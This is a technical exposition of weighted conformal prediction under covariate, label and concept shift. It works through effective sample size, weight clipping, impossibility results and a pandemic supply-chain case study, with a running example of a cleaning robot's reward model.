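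Joshi and colleagues tested their method on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells that had received one of 1,339 genetic treatments. The model has to identify the treatment. Its training data came from 37 laboratory experiments, and each of 14 other experiments served in turn as the deployment distribution. With a target of 90%, their method's coverage differed from the target by an average of 1.56 percentage points. The average difference was 2.62 points for the doubly robust method of Yang and colleagues, 4.03 for weighted conformal prediction with a classifier's odds as weights, and 5.36 without weights. Weighting by estimated odds removed only about a quarter of the error found without weights. They treat the differences between experiments as covariate shift, but some of the remaining error may have another cause.

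Kernel mean matching also finds weights without estimating the ratio. It looks for weights between 0 and a fixed maximum that make the weighted calibration inputs resemble the deployment inputs, as measured by the averages of a large family of functions. In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) add a selective version for deployment inputs that have no close counterparts in calibration. It chooses the weights and which deployment inputs to keep at the same time, and the user sets the minimum share to keep. On molecular property prediction benchmarks, they report that their approach more than halved the gap between actual and intended coverage. The selective version's coverage applies only to the inputs it keeps, and it drops those that least resemble the calibration inputs.

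### Effective sample size

Even perfect weights make coverage more variable if a few calibration cases carry most of the weight. The standard measure of this cost is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w(X_i))² / Σ w(X_i)².

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals n when all the weights are equal. In a sample of 1,000 rooms, 900 of them ordinary and 100 under renovation, the weights add up to 900 × 0.556 + 100 × 5 = 1,000, and the squared weights add up to 900 × 0.309 + 100 × 25 = 2,778. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000²/2,778 = 360, so the 1,000 rooms the developers paid inspectors to rate provide about as much information as 360 equally weighted rooms.

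In large samples, n/n_eff approaches E_P[w(X)²], which equals 1 + χ². Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far Q is from P. The divergence is zero when Q and P are identical and 1.78 in the robot example.

Tibshirani and colleagues call the formula for n_eff a heuristic, though in the airfoil experiment it accounted for nearly all of the extra variation. Lou and Luo later derived it by taking a Bayesian posterior for the calibration distribution, reweighting it by w, and finding that n_eff is the sample size of the closest standard approximation to the result. Neither justification uses the scores, although the spread of coverage also depends on which cases the prediction set misses.

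### How much coverage varies between calibration samples

*Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2024) gave the first bounds on how much training-conditional coverage varies under weighting. The bounds grew with B, the largest value w can take, and showed how the error shrinks with more data. But they contained a constant of unknown size, so a user couldn't calculate a safety margin from them.

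In his September 2026 work, Pournaderi replaces them with explicit bounds. The argument starts from a fixed score q, the threshold that would cover a share 1−α−γ of deployment cases. Suppose the threshold computed from the calibration sample undercovers by more than γ, so that it lies below q. Then the calibration cases with scores below q must already hold at least a share 1−α of the total weight, which means that

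(1/n) Σ w(X_i) · (1{S_i < q} − (1 − α)) ≥ 0,

where S_i is the score of case i and 1{S_i < q} is 1 if that score is below q and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this average is at most −γ. So undercoverage by more than γ requires an average of n independent terms to exceed its expected value by at least γ, and standard inequalities limit how often that happens.

The limit depends mainly on the variance of the terms. For large samples, the variance of training-conditional coverage is approximately

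[α²(1 + χ²) + α(1 − 2α) · w̄_miss] / n,

where w̄_miss is the average weight of the deployment cases that the prediction set misses. Without a shift, every weight is 1 and the formula gives the familiar α(1−α)/n. If the misses are unrelated to the weights, it gives α(1−α)(1+χ²)/n, which agrees with the effective sample size. If the misses fall on heavily weighted inputs, the variance is larger.

The robot is in this last position because the weighted interval misses only rooms under renovation, which all have a weight of 5. With 1,000 calibration rooms and α = 0.1, the standard deviation of coverage is 2.1 percentage points, about the same as with 210 equally weighted rooms. Calculating it from the effective sample size of 360 would give only 1.6 points.

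A user doesn't know in advance which cases the set will miss, but can assume the worst case, where it misses the inputs with the largest weights. Then w̄_miss is the average of w over the share α of deployment cases where w is largest. Pournaderi's bound uses this tail average, and B appears only in a term that shrinks faster as n grows.

In his running example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration distribution and about 1% of the deployment distribution, and nothing else changes. The weight w is about 21 inside the subgroup and 0.99 elsewhere. A bound that scales with B treats the calibration sample as if it were 21 times smaller. But the accepted error rate is α = 5%, so even if the set misses the entire subgroup, most of its misses are outside it. The tail average is 5.2, and 1 + χ² is only 1.2. With 2,000 calibration cases, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.5 points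 if the misses are unrelated to the subgroup and 1.1 points at worst. Using B in place of both quantities gives 2.2 points.

B is the right measure only when w is always either 0 or B. The deployment distribution then lies entirely within a part of the calibration distribution, and the calibration cases outside that part are useless.

Pournaderi also proves a lower bound on the coverage error. For any covariate shift with a bounded ratio, and any method that sets a single threshold from a large enough calibration sample, some distribution of scores makes coverage off by at least a constant times √((1+χ²)α(1−α)/n) with probability at least 1/4. Choosing the threshold differently therefore can't remove the dependence on the chi-squared divergence.

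In a simulation with 2,000 calibration cases and a target of 95%, the ordinary weighted threshold gave coverage below the target for about half of all calibration samples. Raising the target by a margin from Pournaderi's bounds made this rare, but the margin must be smaller than α, or the prediction set contains every label. With α = 5%, a maximum weight of 4 and 95% confidence, his simplest bound needs at least 9,600 calibration cases to give a finite set, and a sharper one needs 1,100.

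### Unbounded weights and infinite divergence

In *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) removes the assumption that w has a maximum. He proves that, regardless of the largest weight, the error in the weighted distribution of scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if and only if χ² is finite.

Suppose calibration inputs follow a normal distribution and deployment inputs follow the same distribution shifted by one standard deviation. The weight grows without limit as inputs move further in the direction of the shift, but 1 + χ² is only e, or about 2.7, so 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of about 370. With a shift of two standard deviations, 1 + χ² is e⁴ and the effective sample size is about 18. Small shifts in many features also add up. If each of 20 independent features shifts by half a standard deviation, 1 + χ² is e⁵ and the effective sample size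 is about 7. This is one reason weighting is hard for images and text even when the true ratio is known.

The divergence is infinite if the deployment inputs are normal with more than twice the variance of the calibration inputs. Extreme inputs are then so much more common at deployment that rare calibration cases with huge weights dominate the sum of squared weights. If the probability that w exceeds t falls roughly like t⁻ᵖ, with p between 1 and 2, and the scores of the most extreme inputs are unrelated to their weights, the coverage error shrinks like 1/n^(1−1/p), apart from a slowly changing factor. With three times the variance, p is 1.5 and the error shrinks like 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many calibration cases rather than the usual four.

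In large samples, the errors also follow a stable law instead of a normal distribution. Very large errors are much more common under a stable law, so a safety margin based on the normal distribution is invalid. The marginal guarantee still holds because the ratio is finite at every input, but it is an average over calibration samples and becomes less and less informative about any one of them.

Many proofs require the user to estimate w on data separate from the calibration sample. Pournaderi shows in the same paper that, for suitably well-behaved estimates, reusing the calibration inputs does no harm in large samples and can even make coverage less variable than using the true ratio. Suppose that 12% of the rooms in a calibration sample happen to be under renovation instead of the expected 10%. With the true weights of 0.556 and 5, these rooms hold 55% of the total weight. If the developers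 compute the weights from the sample's own 12%, the rooms hold exactly 50%, the correct share. A user who measures the remaining variation by resampling the data has to re-estimate the weights each time, because keeping them fixed gives the wrong answer.

### Thin overlap

Even where overlap holds, some kinds of deployment input may be very rare in calibration. Suppose a fire has left 20% of the new building's rooms smoke-damaged, but such rooms make up only 0.1% of the calibration distribution. Their weight is then 0.2/0.001 = 200, while all other rooms have a weight of about 0.8. A calibration sample of 1,000 rooms will contain about one smoke-damaged room, and the weights of all the rooms in the sample will then add up to about 1,000.

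A new smoke-damaged room adds its own weight of 200, which is 17% of the new total of 1,200. That exceeds α = 10%, so the prediction set contains every possible reward, as it did with the sample of 40 rooms. The set covers the true reward but is useless as a prediction, though the developers can at least infer from it that they have almost no evidence about such rooms.

The smoke-damaged room can also widen the intervals for other rooms. The 999 other calibration rooms have only 80% of the weight, so the threshold can't reach 90% of the weight without including the smoke-damaged room. If the reward model's error is largest there, that error sets the width of the interval for every other room in the building.

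The effective sample size (n_eff) is an unreliable warning here. It is 25 when the calibration sample contains one smoke-damaged room. But 37% of calibration samples contain no such room, so all their weights are equal and n_eff is 1,000, even though the developers have no evidence about a fifth of the building. Lou and Luo treat n_eff as a one-sided check, in which a low value indicates a problem but a high value doesn't rule one out.

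If smoke-damaged rooms can't occur in the calibration data, their likelihood ratio is infinite. Lei and Candès return the whole real line as the prediction set for such inputs, so coverage holds even without overlap. A user can also decline to make predictions for them, as in the selective version of kernel mean matching. Lou and Luo show that their guarantee still holds for the remaining inputs if the decision to abstain depends only on the inputs.

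### Clipping

Users often clip the weights to avoid infinite prediction sets and unstable thresholds, replacing any weight above a chosen maximum with that maximum. If the robot's developers cap the weights at 20, the calibration weights add up to 820. A new smoke-damaged room then adds 20, or 2.4% of the new total of 840, so its prediction set becomes a finite interval.

That interval is based almost entirely on rooms without smoke damage. If the reward model's errors are larger in smoke-damaged rooms than anywhere else, the threshold is about the 92nd percentile of the errors in the other rooms, and the interval misses the true reward of every new smoke-damaged room. The other rooms make up 80% of new rooms, so overall coverage is 0.8 × 92.3%, or about 74%.

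| One smoke-damaged room among 1,000 | True weights | Weights capped at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 25 | 646 |
| Prediction set for a new smoke-damaged room | Every reward | A finite interval |
| Coverage of smoke-damaged rooms | 100% | 0% |
| Coverage of all rooms in the new building | About 100% | 74% |

Clipping has introduced a failure that the developers can't see, unlike the earlier one. Coverage has fallen well below its target, but every set now looks informative and the effective sample size has risen from 25 to 646.

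Clipping the weights is legitimate if the user corrects for it. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, estimate the clipped ratio directly and then run weighted conformal prediction with a slightly higher coverage target. The true ratio averages 1 over the calibration distribution, so the amount by which the clipped ratio's average falls below 1 is the deployment probability that the cap has removed. With a cap of 20, the average is 0.82, so the cap has removed 18 percentage points. Adding these to a 90% target gives 108%, which is impossible to reach with finite prediction sets, so the corrected sets are infinite again.

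In Pournaderi's subgroup example, clipping requires a much smaller correction. A cap of 1 makes the threshold much more stable but removes about one percentage point of deployment probability, so the user raises the target from 95% to 96%. His criterion for choosing the cap allows larger weights as data accumulate. It selects a cap of 5 for 2,000 calibration cases, 10 for 5,000, and none for 20,000. The correction is feasible here because the subgroup makes up only 1% of deployment cases, well below the 5% error rate.

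Rescaling clipped weights to average 1 leaves the threshold unchanged, but the average no longer shows the 18-point shortfall. A classifier can also clip weights without anyone intending it. With equal numbers of calibration and deployment rooms in the pool, the correct probability that a smoke-damaged room comes from deployment is 99.5%. A classifier that has seen only one such room from calibration might well put it at 95%. The odds are then 19 instead of 200, which has about the same effect as a cap of 20, but nobody corrects for it because the cap wasn't set deliberately.

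## Why does weighting fail when the relation between input and label changes?

Clipping and poor estimation damage coverage by making the weights wrong, but coverage can also fail when every weight is correct. Suppose the inspectors who rated the calibration rooms liked to see builders' tools put away. In the new building, inspectors lower a room's rating if the robot has moved the tools, because the builders want them left in place. The reward model still gives high ratings for tidied tools, so its errors in rooms under renovation are now uniform between 1 and 5 instead of between 0 and 3. Its errors in ordinary rooms are unchanged.

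The developers can't see this in the features of the rooms. Half of the rooms are under renovation, as before, so the weights are still 0.556 and 5 and the threshold is still 2.4. The interval covers every ordinary room but only (2.4 − 1)/4 = 35% of rooms under renovation, so overall coverage is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 35% = 67.5%.

| | Only the mix of rooms changes | The ratings change too |
|---|---|---|
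| Weight of a room under renovation | 5 | 5 |
| Effective sample size of 1,000 rooms | 360 | 360 |
| Interval | ±2.4 | ±2.4 |
| Coverage of ordinary rooms | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage of rooms under renovation | 80% | 35% |
| Overall coverage | 90% | 67.5% |

The developers can observe the first three rows of the table, and those rows are identical. Thin overlap produced infinite prediction sets, from which the developers could infer that they had almost no evidence about smoke-damaged rooms. Here the intervals are as narrow as before, because the weights reflect how unusual a room's features are, and the developers have seen many rooms with these features.

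A threshold of 4.2 would bring coverage back to 90%, but reweighting the calibration sample can't produce that threshold because no error in the sample is larger than 3. Collecting data from more rooms in the old building would only make the developers more certain of the 2.4 threshold.

### The missing factor

The likelihood ratio of a whole case, input and label together, is a product of two ratios:

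q(x, y)/p(x, y) = [q(x)/p(x)] · [q(y | x)/p(y | x)] = w(x) · r(x, y).

The conditional ratio r(x, y) measures how much more likely label y is at deployment than in calibration, given input x. Under covariate shift it equals 1 everywhere, which is why p(y | x) cancelled in the coverage proof.

The proof itself doesn't need that cancellation. Tibshirani and colleagues prove coverage for any weighted exchangeable cases and obtain covariate shift as a corollary. Independent cases from P and Q are weighted exchangeable whenever the full ratio is finite, whatever kind of shift separates the two distributions. Calibration case i then has the weight

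p_i(x, y) = w(X_i) r(X_i, Y_i) / (Σ_j w(X_j) r(X_j, Y_j) + w(x) r(x, y)),

and the new case has w(x) r(x, y) divided by the same total. These weights depend on the candidate label y, so the user computes a separate threshold for each label and keeps the labels whose scores are within their own thresholds. The rest of the argument about the bag of cases goes through as before, and coverage is at least 1−α.

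So the theorem survives concept shift, but to apply it the user has to know r, and unlabelled inputs contain no information about it. At any input x, the average of r over the old distribution of labels is

Σ_y p(y | x) · r(x, y) = Σ_y q(y | x) = 1.

Averaging the full ratio over the labels therefore gives w(x), whatever r is. The rooms in the new building have the same distribution of features whether the inspectors have kept their standards or reversed them. A classifier that compares rooms from the two buildings estimates w, and more unrated rooms, however many, would improve only that estimate. To estimate w · r in the same way, it would need rated rooms from the new building.

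Sometimes r is undefined, so it can't be estimated. Suppose the features of a room fully determine its rating, and a certain kind of room used to get an 8 and now gets a 3. The probability of a 3 for that kind of room has gone from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1/0. The probability of an 8 has gone from 1 to 0, so every calibration room of that kind has a weight of zero. Overlap holds for the inputs, because both buildings have such rooms, but it fails for pairs of inputs and labels. When labels are deterministic, this happens at every input whose label has changed.

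A little randomness in the labels makes the ratio finite but not useful. If ratings of a given room follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, and the average falls by three points, then 1 + χ² for the full ratio is e⁹, or about 8,100. Even if the developers knew r exactly, 8,100 rated rooms of that kind would have an effective sample size of about one.

Concept shift can also make labels noisier without changing the typical label. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) pairs an example of this with a covariate shift that has a similar outcome. In the covariate-shift example, inputs whose labels were always uncertain become more common, while in the concept-shift example the uncertainty is new. Both deployments contain more inputs with uncertain labels than the calibration sample did, but weighting by w can correct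 only for those whose labels were already uncertain.

### When only the label frequencies change

Under label shift, the distribution of inputs given labels stays the same, so the full ratio simplifies in a different way:

q(x, y)/p(x, y) = [q(y) · p(x | y)] / [p(y) · p(x | y)] = q(y)/p(y).

The user therefore only needs to know how much more or less common each label has become. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat covariate shift and label shift as two uses of the same weighting scheme. In the flu clinic, flu accounted for 5% of visits in October and 20% in January. Whatever their symptoms, patients with flu get a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and all other patients get a weight of 0.80/0.95 = 0.84.

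The clinic can work out the January figure without diagnosing anyone in January. In both months, 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. If a share q of patients has flu, the share with a fever is

0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.7q.

In October, 13.5% of patients had a fever. If the clinic finds that 24% of its January patients have one, then q must be 20%. The method works because fever is more common with flu than without it. If it were equally common in both groups, the clinic couldn't use the fever rate to work out q.

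Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, use an estimator that applies this principle to a classifier's predictions instead of the fever. They prove that coverage approaches 1−α as the amount of data grows if the estimated ratios converge to the true ones, apart from a technical exception when the weighted scores jump exactly at the threshold. In a simulation with three classes, and on wine-quality data resampled to change the class frequencies, ordinary conformal sets fell short of their target coverage. Weighting by the true ratios restored coverage, and weighting by the estimated ratios nearly restored it. As in the airfoil experiment, the resampling guaranteed that the assumption held.

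A separate threshold for each label also works under label shift. The scores of flu patients have the same distribution in both months, so a threshold set on October's flu patients also works for January's, and the clinic doesn't have to know how common flu has become. Numerical labels take too many values to calibrate one by one. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Regression under Target Shift* (2025) extends weighting to them, even when the deployment data have no labels, but warns that missing labels make the deployment distribution hard to identify.

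The January calculation relies on the assumption that this is label shift. Suppose instead that people without a fever have started to stay at home. The fever rate among visitors could rise to the same 24%, but this would be covariate shift, and a patient with a fever would still have a 30% chance of having flu, compared with 67% under label shift. The clinic's unlabelled records look the same in both cases, so the clinic needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as whether its waiting room has emptied. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe meaningful reasoning about uncertainty at deployment as "hopeless without any additional information about the type of distribution shift".

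### When a known policy changes

A user who knows what changed the relation can also recover the conditional ratio. Suppose a news site shows each reader one of two articles. Readers like article A with probability 80% and article B with probability 40%. If the site shows each article half the time, 60% of readers like what they see. If it then shows A 90% of the time, 76% do. When the input is the reader and the label is their reaction, this is concept shift, because the readers are the same but the distribution of their reactions has changed. The conditional ratio is 0.76/0.60 = 1.27 for a reader who likes the article and 0.24/0.40 = 0.60 for one who doesn't.

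Statisticians call this setting a contextual bandit. A policy observes a context x, picks an action a with probability π(a | x), and receives an outcome y. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, want prediction sets for the outcomes of a new policy, π\*, using only records from an old one, π_b. The contexts have the same distribution under both, so w(x) = 1 and the full ratio is

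r(x, y) = Σ_a p(y | x, a) π\*(a | x) / Σ_a p(y | x, a) π_b(a | x).

The user knows the new policy and can estimate the other two quantities from the records. Taufiq and colleagues show that weighting by the true r gives coverage of at least 1−α, and that using estimated weights lowers this guarantee by at most half their average absolute error. The second result extends Lei and Candès's bound to weights that depend on the label.

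They tested the method on simulated data with four actions and 5,000 calibration cases, making the new policy increasingly different from the old one. Unweighted 90% sets covered 90% of outcomes when the policies were the same, then 87% and 85% as they diverged. With estimated weights, coverage stayed between 90% and 91%. Calibrating separately for each action and taking the union of the resulting sets gave 96% coverage, because the union does not depend on how often the new policy takes each action.

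On a Microsoft dataset of 30,000 user-website pairs, the unweighted sets instead covered the outcome too often. Their coverage rose from 91% to 96% as the policies diverged, while the weighted sets' coverage stayed between 89% and 91%. A change in the relation between input and label can therefore make outcomes easier or harder to cover.

The method requires p(y | x, a) to stay the same. It also requires the usual conditions for learning about one policy from data collected under another, which *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) lists for a closely related method. The recorded outcome must be the one the recorded action would produce for that case. No unrecorded factor may influence both the action and the outcome. The old policy must have taken every action with at least some minimum probability in every context.

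Whether a shift counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on what the user includes in the input. If the input were the reader together with the article, the news site would face only covariate shift, because more readers see A and each article is as popular as before. The same applies to the wet paint that the robot's reward model didn't record. Adding the right variable to the input can turn concept shift into covariate shift, but the user has to know which variable it is and have recorded it in the calibration cases. For the builders who want their tools left alone, that variable would be their wishes. If every calibration room came from buildings where people wanted the tools put away, recording those wishes would leave no overlap between the calibration cases and the builders' rooms.

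### What weighting removes and what it leaves

Most real shifts change both the inputs and their relation to the labels. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, separate the two effects by comparing three distributions of scores:

- V_P, the scores of calibration inputs with their calibration labels.
- V_M, the scores that deployment inputs would have if labels still followed the calibration relation.
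- V_Q, the scores of deployment inputs with their deployment labels.

They measure the distance between distributions with the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the average amount by which scores must move to turn one distribution into another. By the triangle inequality,

W(V_P, V_Q) ≤ W(V_P, V_M) + W(V_M, V_Q).

The distance from V_P to V_M comes from the change in inputs, and the distance from V_M to V_Q comes from the change in the relation between input and label. Weighting the calibration scores by w(x) turns V_P into V_M exactly, whether or not that relation has changed, so it removes the first distance but not the second.

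In the robot example, the average error is 0.6 points in the calibration mix of rooms, 1.0 in the new mix with the old ratings, and 1.75 in the new mix with the new ratings. Each distribution has larger errors than the one before at every quantile, so the distances are the differences between these averages. Weighting removes 0.4 of the total 1.15 points and leaves 0.75. This partial correction still raises overall coverage from 48.2% to 67.5%. The unweighted interval of ±0.964 would cover 96.4% of ordinary rooms but no rooms under renovation.

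But weighting doesn't always help, because the two effects can offset each other. Suppose half of the calibration rooms were under renovation, but only 10% of the rooms in the new building are. Suppose also that the inspectors' standards for ordinary rooms have changed, so that their errors are uniform between 0 and 2 instead of between 0 and 1. The unweighted threshold is 2.4, which covers every ordinary room and 80% of those under renovation, for an overall coverage of 98%. The correct weights reflect the easier mix and lower the threshold to 0.964. This covers only 48.2% of ordinary rooms and 32.1% of those under renovation, so overall coverage drops to 46.6%.

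In this second example, weighting the calibration scores increases their Wasserstein distance to the deployment scores from 0.24 to 0.45. The triangle inequality only bounds the total distance from above, so removing one term lowers the bound but may increase the distance. A user who shrinks the intervals because the new inputs look easy relies more on the old relation between input and label than one who leaves the intervals unchanged.

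Xu and colleagues also convert the distance W into a bound on the loss of coverage, √(2L·W), where L is the maximum density of the calibration scores. For the robot in the first example, after weighting, L is 2/3 and W is 0.75, so the bound is 100 percentage points, while the actual loss is 22.5. The bound is more useful in training, where they reduce it, but this requires labelled data from several distributions, and the deployment distribution must be a mixture of them.

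All three distributions in the decomposition are distributions of scores, so concept shift can reduce coverage only if it changes the distribution of the scores. For example, if the inspectors used to rate a room one point above the model's rating and now rate it one point below, the label has changed by two points but the absolute error is the same. The developers can't check whether the score distribution has changed, or check r, without new ratings.

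### Two deployments that look the same

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that no algorithm can achieve class-conditional coverage without r, whatever pattern it finds in the unlabelled inputs. Class-conditional coverage is stricter than marginal coverage because the sets must contain the true label in at least 1−α of the cases of each class separately. With α = 0.1, a diagnostic tool must include flu in the sets of at least 90% of patients who have flu, however rare flu is.

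Their proof constructs two deployment distributions that produce the same observable data but need different thresholds. Here is a version with the flu clinic. Among the new patients, 20% have a rash, and a further 10% have flu with a fever and no rash. The tool learned from patients whose flu never came with a rash, so it scores flu as a very poor fit for anyone who has one. Now consider two possibilities:

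- The rash has nothing to do with flu, and none of the patients with a rash has flu.
- A new strain of flu causes the rash, and all of the patients with a rash have flu.

The clinic has the same old records and sees the same symptoms whether or not the rash is a sign of flu. If the rash is unrelated to flu, a threshold based on flu patients with a fever is high enough. If every patient with a rash has flu, then flu patients make up 30% of all patients, and two thirds of them have a rash. The sets may omit flu for at most a tenth of flu patients, or 3% of all patients. Patients with a rash make up 20% of all patients, so even if all the omissions fall on them, the sets must include flu for at least 17 of every 20, or 85%.

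Any method that uses no new diagnoses behaves in the same way under both possibilities. If it is valid under both, it includes flu for at least 85% of patients with a rash even when none of them has it. The average set is then larger by 0.17 diagnoses than it needs to be. In general, let m be the share of deployment inputs in the ambiguous group, and let θ be the share of the class that falls in this group if the whole group belongs to the class. The excess is at least

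m(θ − α)/θ,

provided that θ is greater than α. The result covers every possible rule for forming sets, including randomised ones, and it holds with unlimited old records and unlimited unlabelled inputs.

A similar argument works for marginal coverage. Suppose inspectors give whole-number ratings from 0 to 10, and the relation between features and ratings may have changed in a share m of the new building's rooms. For any rating y, it is possible that inspectors would now rate all of those rooms y. A method with 90% coverage misses at most 10% of all rooms, so even if all its misses fall in the changed rooms, its prediction sets include y for at least a share 1 − 0.1/m of them. The method receives the same data whichever y is correct, so if it has 90% coverage in every case, its sets must include each of the eleven ratings for at least that share of the changed rooms.

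With m = 0.5, the share is 80%, so the sets for those rooms contain at least 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 ratings on average, although a single rating would have been enough in each imagined building. If the relation may have changed everywhere, then m = 1, and each rating must appear in the set with probability at least 90%, as it must when a method guarantees coverage at every input. If the scale of ratings has no upper limit, the average set size is infinite.

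The argument does not restrict the method if m is at most α. If a change affects only 5% of rooms and the allowed error rate is 10%, the method can be wrong about every changed room and still achieve marginal coverage, provided that its misses among the other rooms make up no more than 5% of all rooms. Class-conditional coverage is stricter here, because a small share of all cases can be a large share of one class.

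The extra width of the interval also depends on how many possibilities the user has to allow for. If the robot's developers need to allow only for the builders' change of preference, a threshold of 4.2 gives at least 90% coverage whether or not that change has happened. If nothing has changed, the interval covers every room and extends 1.8 points further than necessary on each side.

Han and colleagues stress that their result concerns unrestricted shifts. Assuming covariate shift, label shift or a limit on the density ratio rules out some possible deployments, so a method without new labels can still be valid and useful under such an assumption. For instance, *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) derives lower bounds on coverage from unlabelled deployment data by assuming a limit on how far the inputs within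 each class can move. Such guarantees depend on the added assumption, which can't be confirmed with the unlabelled data.

Han and colleagues also tested old calibration data on real shifts, using a separate threshold for each class, which would have been the right correction under label shift. The separate thresholds raised coverage of the worst class from 19% to 86% when a set of household images changed from clip art to photographs. They did not help in a move between two collections of human movements recorded with different sensors. Overall coverage there was about 50% with or without them, against a target of 90%, and coverage of the worst class was close to zero. The old thresholds gave no advance indication of which would happen. These failures fit the theory but don't prove that concept shift caused them, since a change of sensor also alters the inputs.

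### Eight prediction tasks during the pandemic

Users often monitor deployed models with tests that compare new inputs with old ones. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examines how informative such tests were for supply-chain predictions during COVID-19. In eight tasks, a model has to fill in details of business records, such as the payment terms of an order or the plant that will supply an item. The number of possible answers ranges from 13 to 459, depending on the task.

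For each task, Lee trained 50 gradient-boosted decision tree models with different random seeds on records from before February 2020. Lee calibrated unweighted 90% prediction sets on half of the records from February to July, then measured coverage on the other half and on records from after July to see how well it lasted. As a placebo test, Lee repeated the procedure on pre-pandemic data, training on 2018, calibrating on the first half of 2019 and testing on the second half.

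| Task | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Loss (points) | Loss in the 2019 placebo (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Delivery terms (orders) | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 1.8 |
| Delivery terms (items) | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 0.6 |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 1.5 |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 2.0 |
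| Shipping conditions | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 0.5 |
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 0.0 |

Three standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks. One trains a classifier to distinguish earlier records from later ones, and the classifier was right more than 99.9% of the time. Another compares averages of many functions of the inputs and gave p-values below 0.002. The third is the population stability index, a monitoring measure from credit scoring. Lee counted any value above 0.002 as a detection, although the conventional alarm level is 0.1, so even small shifts counted. The correlation between the size of the detected shift and the loss of coverage did not exceed 0.19 for any of the three tests. They would have given a user the same alarm for sales offices, where coverage was unaffected, as for payment terms, where it fell sharply.

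Document numbers are part of the explanation. Every new order has a new number, and the earlier and later periods had only about 2% of these values in common. A classifier can therefore easily identify later records, even if nothing relevant to the prediction has changed. The loss of coverage depends on how much the prediction model relies on the document number. In the shipping-conditions and sales-group tasks, it was the most important feature, and coverage fell by more than 70 points. The sales-office models relied heavily on the sales organisation, which had many of the same values in both periods, and their coverage hardly fell.

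The same thing happens within the shipping-point task. The average coverage loss across the 50 models was 18.5 points, but the median was only 1.2, so most models kept their coverage while a few failed badly. All 50 models had the same records, so a test that uses only the inputs must give the same result for all of them.

Monitoring the models' own uncertainty would have been misleading. In the three tasks with the largest losses, the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of the model's uncertainty, fell after July. The models became more confident and their prediction sets shrank while coverage fell sharply. Entropy rose in the tasks with smaller losses for which Lee reports it.

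Lee proposes a different warning sign that is available before deployment: the share of a model's total feature importance that belongs to its most important feature. Across 16 tasks, these eight and eight from other fields, this share had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage. It measures how fragile a model is, so it may distinguish between models that face the same inputs. However, Lee's cut-off of 40% flagged the sales-office task, which was fine, and missed a network-intrusion task that lost 16 points on average. The correlation was also much weaker for random forests and neural networks than for boosted trees.

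The study doesn't separate covariate shift from concept shift, and both were probably present. Document numbers that had never occurred before violate the overlap assumption, and a classifier that is right 99.9% of the time implies weights so extreme that most weighted prediction sets would have been infinite. But order numbers were presumably also new in the second half of 2019, when no task lost more than two points. Although this comparison isn't exact, because the placebo models had a shorter training period, it suggests that the pandemic also changed how companies shipped and paid for goods, which comparing inputs could not have shown.

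## Which new data or assumptions restore a guarantee?

The robot's developers need new ratings to tell whether inspectors in the new building have changed their standards, because old ratings and unrated rooms can't show this. If new ratings are too slow or expensive to collect, the developers can instead assume a limit on the change and widen the intervals to allow for it.

### Nine new ratings, or 29

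The simplest remedy is to replace the old calibration sample with one from the new building. The developers draw rooms there at random, ask the building's inspectors to rate them, and run ordinary conformal prediction on the results. They don't need to retrain the reward model. The sampled rooms are exchangeable with the rooms the robot will clean next, so the rank argument applies without weights, however much the new building differs from the old ones.

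Nine ratings are enough for a finite 90% interval. With n ratings, the threshold is the ⌈0.9(n+1)⌉-th smallest error, which is finite only if 0.9(n+1) ≤ n, which means n ≥ 9. With nine ratings, the threshold is the largest of the nine errors, and the error in the next room exceeds it with probability 1/10. Errors in the new building are uniform from 0 to 1 in ordinary rooms and from 1 to 5 in rooms under renovation, so the largest of nine averages about 4.2, a threshold that no reweighting of the old sample could produce.

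The rule's coverage varies widely from sample to sample, though. It covers less than 90% of new rooms if all nine errors fall below the 90% quantile of the new errors, which happens with probability 0.9⁹, or 39%. It covers less than 80% with probability 0.8⁹, or 13%. But only about 3% of samples give a rule that covers fewer rooms than the weighted intervals, which covered 67.5%.

Suppose the developers want to be 95% sure that the rule they end up with covers at least 90% of rooms. If they again use the largest error, the probability of failure with n ratings is 0.9ⁿ, which must be at most 0.05. It is 5.2% with 28 ratings and 4.7% with 29, so they need 29. The extra confidence requires wider intervals. The largest of 29 errors averages about 4.7 and covers 96.7% of rooms on average. With 46 ratings, they could use the second largest error instead.

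These numbers are small, but the rated rooms must be a random sample of the rooms where the robot will work, not nine rooms that happened to be easy to inspect. The inspectors must also be able to judge the right rating, which may be hard in a novel situation.

A single threshold of 4.2 is far larger than ordinary rooms need. Separate thresholds would be about 0.9 for ordinary rooms and 4.6 for rooms under renovation, or 2.75 on average. But each kind of room would then need its own nine ratings, and the developers would have to know which kinds to separate.

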